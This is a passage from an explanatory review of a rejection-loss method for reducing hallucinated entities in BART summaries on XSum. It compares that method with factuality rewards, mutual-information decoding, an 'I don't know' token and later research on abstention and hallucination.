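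Three annotators also judged a common set of 50 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.309. It rose to 0.615 on the pairs where all three picked a winner. Cao and colleagues suspect that ties caused much of the disagreement, because when both summaries contained errors, some annotators chose the one with fewer and others marked them as equally non-factual.

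### Which entities does the model reject?

Cao and colleagues ran a more direct test on the 240 summaries in XEnt's test set. Standard BART had written the summaries, and people had labelled each entity in them. For each of the 835 entities, the researchers gave the rejection model the article and the summary text before that entity, then let it continue, with the rejection class as a possible output.

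| Entity in BART's summary | Number | Model wrote the same entity | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 583 | 81.8% | 13.0% |
| Factual hallucination | 118 | 64.4% | 25.4% |
| Non-factual hallucination | 134 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

In most of the remaining cases, the model replaced the entity with a description, such as "an elderly woman" for a woman whose age BART had given as 90.

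The percentages correspond to about 104 rejected non-factual entities, 76 supported ones and 30 factual hallucinations, so only about half of all rejections were of non-factual entities. The paper emphasises the 77.6%, but supported entities far outnumber non-factual ones, so even a low rate of false alarms means many supported entities are rejected. Half is still three times the share expected from rejecting at random, since non-factual entities make up 16% of the total.

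With α = 2, the model rejected 68.7% of the non-factual entities and 6.8% of the others. About two thirds of its rejections were correct. Cao and colleagues don't report how this higher value would affect the summaries.

The model was much better than I expected at telling true from false among details that the article doesn't support. It rejected 77.6% of the false ones but only 25.4% of the true ones, without any labels. This fits the idea that the rejection probability measures how predictable a detail is, if true details tend to be easier to guess than false ones.

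Rejection only lowers a candidate's ranking, so a correct name or figure that is wrongly rejected can still appear in the summary. But the mistake can steer the search away from a sentence that contains it, which may account for part of the drop in ROUGE.

### Errors outside named entities

XEnt labels only named entities, so it can't be used to judge how the method deals with other mistakes. One of the two examples in the paper's appendix is the Belfast summary that has a woman both granted bail and remanded in custody. The other is about a hospital helping to set up a registry for twin-to-twin transfusion syndrome, in which twins in the womb share a placenta but receive unequal amounts of blood. Standard BART placed the hospital in Swansea and whole-example truncation placed it in Worcestershire, but according to the reference, the work is under way in Bristol. The new method left out the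 location but wrote that the registry would help "babies born with a rare blood disorder". The article describes a problem with the blood supply before birth, and the summary doesn't mention twins.

Errors like these are common on XSum. Tang and colleagues sorted 1,138 faulty XSum summaries that each contained a single type of error. In 508 of them (45%), the summary was wrong about what had happened, or the whole sentence was wrong, rather than just a noun phrase. Most of these summaries came from models older than BART, so the share for BART may differ. Goyal and Durrett examined BART in a sample of 100 XSum summaries and found that 40% of its errors misrepresented information in the article rather than adding something new. A summary can contain that kind of error even when every name and figure in it is taken correctly from the article.

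## How does it compare with other ways of reducing hallucination?

In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, published a year before the rejection method, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) used human labels to build EntFA, a classifier that detects invented details. They later used it to score the rejection model's summaries. EntFA judges a named entity mainly from two probabilities. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the entity when given only the rest of the summary. The posterior is the probability assigned by a model that is also given the source article.

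### Labels and rewards

A supported entity should become much more probable once the model sees the article, while an invented one should stay improbable because the article contains no evidence for it. True additions, such as "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker", mostly have a high posterior probability too, because the article makes them easy to guess. EntFA also checks whether the entity appears in the article. It then finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and assigns the majority label.

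Two of the paper's authors and three graduate students made those labels by hand, searching Wikipedia or Google for details that the article did not support. With the labels, EntFA told factual from non-factual entities with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for checking whether the entity appears in the article. However, most entities are factual, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. When EntFA had to sort entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it identified 56% of the false ones, and 71% of the entities it flagged as false were false.

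The rejection model with α = 2 rejected 69% of the false entities, and about two thirds of its rejections were correct. It did about as well as EntFA, even though it used no labels and rejected entities without access to the entity itself or the words after it. The comparison is rough because EntFA's figures come from all 800 labelled summaries and the rejection model's from 240 of them. I still think this result is the best argument for rejection over labelling.

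To improve a summariser, Cao, Dong and Cheung ran EntFA on the reference summaries in the training set and used its classifications to set rewards. Each token of an entity classified as non-factual received a penalty of 2 or 4. Every other token received a reward equal to the probability that a standard model gave it, which is at most 1. Training then raised or lowered the probability of each reference token according to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the summary.

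Because of this sum, the penalty also reaches the words that lead up to an invented detail. Suppose ten tokens remain and would each score 0.5, for a total of 5. If three of them belong to an invented amount of money and score −4 each, the total falls to −8.5, and training makes the current token less likely. A phrase such as "has been awarded" can therefore lose probability during training. With the rejection loss, the search has to avoid such phrases instead.

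The labels were essential to these rewards. The team also tried a fixed rule that needs no labels and flags an entity if it is missing from the article and has a higher prior than posterior probability. With rewards from that rule, the DAE classifier accepted 31.3% of summaries, fewer than the 34.6% with standard training. With rewards from EntFA, it accepted up to 40.8%. By EntFA's own count, training with its rewards did not make true additions rarer, whereas the rejection model rejected a quarter of them.

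The paper also helps explain why the rejection model kept most true additions. The researchers compared posterior probabilities from a model trained on XSum with those from one trained on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset. Many true additions were probable only for the XSum model. Entities with a large gap between the two probabilities appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum articles or their summaries, compared with 0.77 times for CNN/DailyMail. The XSum model had apparently learned these details from other BBC stories, which would make them predictable and keep their loss low.

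The group's earliest papers on the problem, *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* and *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (both 2020), correct summaries after a model has written them. The first paper trained its corrector on artificial errors, which turned out to differ greatly from the hallucinations that summarisers produce.

### Decoding by ordinary uncertainty

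Retraining may be unnecessary if a standard model's uncertainty already rises where its text is likely to be unsupported. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) tested this in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, using the 500 XSum references in which annotators had marked unsupported words. For a BART model tuned on XSum, uncertainty, measured as entropy, averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens.

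Their figures also partly support the premise that unsupported details have high loss. The average loss was 3.48 at the first token of an unsupported passage, 2.35 at its later tokens and 2.15 at supported tokens. This is stronger support than Flores and Cohan found on XSum, and it is based on human labels. But the premise holds mainly for the first token, which is consistent with the case where truncation removed "flank" and kept "er".

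The entropies also show why the rejection loss has to be limited to entities. If it applied everywhere with α = 1, contexts with these average losses would have rejection probabilities of about 0.68 and 0.58, which are too close to be very useful.

Van der Poel and colleagues use entropy as a switch. While it is below a threshold, the search scores tokens as usual. Above the threshold, the score becomes

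log *p*(token | document, earlier tokens) − λ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that is not given the document. Subtracting it lowers the score of tokens that are likely regardless of the document, which favours tokens that the document makes more likely. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the document.

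The method needs only a second model, with no change to the summariser, but its effect on BART was tiny. One factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. There was no human evaluation. In a printed example about a drunk driver who killed a police community support officer, an older and weaker summariser correctly reported one death without the new score, but with it wrote that the crash "killed a couple".

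I don't expect this method to help with the Manchester article either. It can change which figure follows "has been awarded £", but the article doesn't support any figure there. The rejection penalty can instead make the model less likely to write "has been awarded £" at all. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) refined the subtraction by comparing each token's probability with its probability given the article's topic. They report more faithful summaries on XSum, but their method still rescores individual tokens.

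In the idealised calculation, the decoding penalty at a doubtful position equals log(*H̄*/α), where *H̄* is the average loss in that context. If the model's probabilities are accurate, *H̄* is the entropy, so a learned rejection probability would add no information beyond entropy, and anyone could compute the penalty from ordinary BART without retraining it.

The learned version may have two advantages over entropy. It learns to reject only at entities, so it should be less affected by uncertainty about wording. It also learns from actual losses, so it could correct for contexts in which the model is regularly overconfident. Cao and colleagues did not compare it with entropy. One could test this directly by giving standard BART a penalty based on its entropy at entities, then comparing the factuality of the two methods' summaries at equal ROUGE.

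### A token for "I don't know"

The closest thing to such a test comes from question answering. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" (IDK) token to existing language models and continued training them on ordinary text. The method resembles learning with rejection but does not seem to be based on it, since the paper cites neither Cao's team nor Thulasidasan's.

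At each position, the training step depends on whether the model's most probable token is the correct one. If it is not, part of the target moves from the correct token to the IDK token. The share that moves is

share = ½ × (1 − *p*(correct token) / *p*(most probable token))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.15. The IDK token's share of the training target is ½ × (1 − 0.15/0.6), or 0.375, so the target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% IDK. The factor of one half keeps the IDK token's share from exceeding the correct token's.

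If the most probable token is correct, the IDK method adds log(1/(1 − *q*)) to the ordinary loss, where *q* is the probability of the IDK token. The rejection loss has a penalty of the same form but applies it at every entity, whether the model is right or wrong. If six figures are equally likely, the share that moves to IDK is zero, because the correct figure is as probable as any other. By contrast, the rejection probability would be 0.44.

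Both methods need safeguards against overuse. Without the factor of one half and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK almost everywhere. Even with both safeguards, training failed for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because their starting probability for IDK was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

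The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions. Precision is the share of given answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Together, they determine the share of questions it answers wrongly.

| Method | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA wrong | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA wrong |
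|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5% | 35.5% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Answer only above a probability threshold | 64.6% | 20.6% | 11.3% | 70.4% | 41.1% | 17.3% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 40.3% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 58.8% | 47.5% | 33.3% |
| Answer only if most sampled answers agree | 68.7% | 20.4% | 9.3% | 68.5% | 52.5% | 24.1% |
| IDK token | 78.1% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 19.7% |

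On PopQA, the IDK token and the probability threshold kept almost the same number of correct answers, but the IDK token left half as many wrong ones. This suggests a learned signal can add something to ordinary measures of uncertainty. However, the threshold was simple, using only the probability of the answer's first token. Agreement between sampled answers, which needs no extra training, came closer to the IDK token's results.

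The original model answered 35.5% of PopQA questions correctly and the new one 20.5%, a drop of more than two fifths. Recall on TriviaQA did not change.

Cohen and colleagues also had the model write summaries. They used greedy decoding and ignored the IDK token, because it would probably appear somewhere in a longer text. ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, fell by at most 0.3 points on three datasets. They didn't measure whether the summaries were more factual. They suggested that future work limit the loss to tokens such as named entities, as Cao's team had done two years earlier.

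### Abstention in newer models

Whether abstaining looks like an improvement depends on the scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that common benchmarks encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. On PopQA, plain accuracy would rank the original Mistral model above the one with the IDK token, by 35.5 to 20.5. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the original would score −29.0 and the IDK model +14.8. ROUGE has a similar defect for summaries. For this reason, *Rejection Improves Reliability (2024)*, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to refuse questions they can't answer, scores them on avoiding errors as well as on correct answers.

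Newer models can also abstain in ordinary words. *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud (2024)* examines fine-tuning examples that require knowledge the model lacks, a problem similar to noisy references. It compares dropping these examples, replacing their answers with refusals, and adding the missing knowledge to the prompt. Dropping the examples and adding the knowledge each reduced hallucination for most models and benchmarks. Models trained on refusals learned to decline the requests on which a standard model hallucinated most. In summarisation, the equivalent of adding the knowledge is to put the missing sum into the article.

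This kind of refusal usually comes at the start of an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit (2026)* lists 17 tokens that clearly begin an admission of not knowing. In 97.6% of test cases, comparing the model's preference for these tokens with its preference for all others correctly predicted whether it would abstain. In most of the exceptions, the model began with a substantive answer and then admitted not knowing.

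A summariser has a different problem, because it usually has most of the information it needs but lacks one detail in the middle of a sentence. *Knowing When to Quit (2026)* comes closer to addressing this by letting a model give up partway through its reasoning. The method stopped wrong attempts more precisely than the alternatives tested, on average in the first half of the text. But it abandons the attempt altogether, while the rejection penalty is used to find another sentence.

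### What is left for the method to do

Anyone can now get a summary by prompting a general-purpose model, without training it on XSum. The model then doesn't learn directly from XSum's reference summaries to add details that are missing from the article, although it can still hallucinate for other reasons. Learning with rejection also requires more access than many users have. The table lists the requirements of each approach.

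| Approach | When it acts | What it needs | Possible with a model one can only prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | Training | Documents with reference summaries | No |
| Factuality reward | Training | The same, plus labelled entities | No |
| Learning with rejection | Training and decoding | The same as truncation, plus automatic entity marking and beam search | No |
| Mutual-information decoding | Decoding | Full token probabilities and a second language model | No |
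| Correction afterwards | After writing | A separate corrector | Yes |

The need for beam search is another obstacle, because sampling one token at a time, like greedy decoding, produces no alternative sentences to rank using the penalty.

The method still makes sense for someone who tunes a smaller model on their own archive, if the archive's summaries contain details that the documents lack. Flores and Cohan found a good example in the Cochrane medical data, where some reference summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that is nowhere in the input. Rejection should work well in this case because the phrase is regular and the date is an unpredictable entity. Once someone has noticed the phrase, though, deleting it from the training data would be simpler.

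No later paper appears to have reused the rejection loss for summaries or repeated the 2022 experiments. Its ancestor from image classification has had more of a following. Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted that loss to label the parts of surgical images. They changed the penalty to

α |log((1 − η)/(1 − *r*))|

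where η is an estimate of the share of wrong labels. The penalty is now zero when *r* equals η, so the network no longer has to give up abstaining as α rises. With 25% artificial noise in images of cataract surgery, their best version beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.35 percentage points in the overlap between predicted and true regions.

The same change might help a summariser with a known rate of unsupported entities. But the model would then assign a rejection *r* of at least η even to entities it can predict perfectly, because both parts of the loss fall as *r* rises towards η.

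### Cheung's later work on hallucination

Cheung, Cao and Dong have since looked for the causes of false statements inside language models. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Lei Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave three models about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is". The prompts come with no source document, so they test what a model remembers rather than its faithfulness to a text.

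Earlier research had found that a model completes such a prompt in two steps. Its lower layers retrieve facts associated with the subject, and attention in its upper layers selects the one that completes the prompt. Yu and colleagues checked whether the correct answer ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary during retrieval. It did in 78% of Llama-2's errors, so in those cases the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it. The figure was only 33% for the older GPT-J, whose errors mostly came from failed retrieval. The team reports that restoring the broken step inside the model reduced hallucination more than the baselines did.

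This complicates the idea behind rejection, that a hallucination is a sign of missing information. A model that has the right answer but selects a wrong one may do so with high confidence. The paper says that methods relying on outward signs such as predictive uncertainty are unreliable.

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which Cheung also co-wrote, studied how irrelevant text causes models to give wrong answers. Asked for the original language of *A Hunting Accident*, a model answered "English". When a sentence about a Toyota car came before the question, it answered "Japanese". Irrelevant sentences changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers, though its accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%.

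The team examined 500 candidate answers that the added irrelevant text had introduced. In 71% of them, the model had combined the right kind of answer, such as a language, with a feature of that text, such as Japan. These errors resemble summaries that garble what an article reports, a problem the rejection loss was not designed to prevent.
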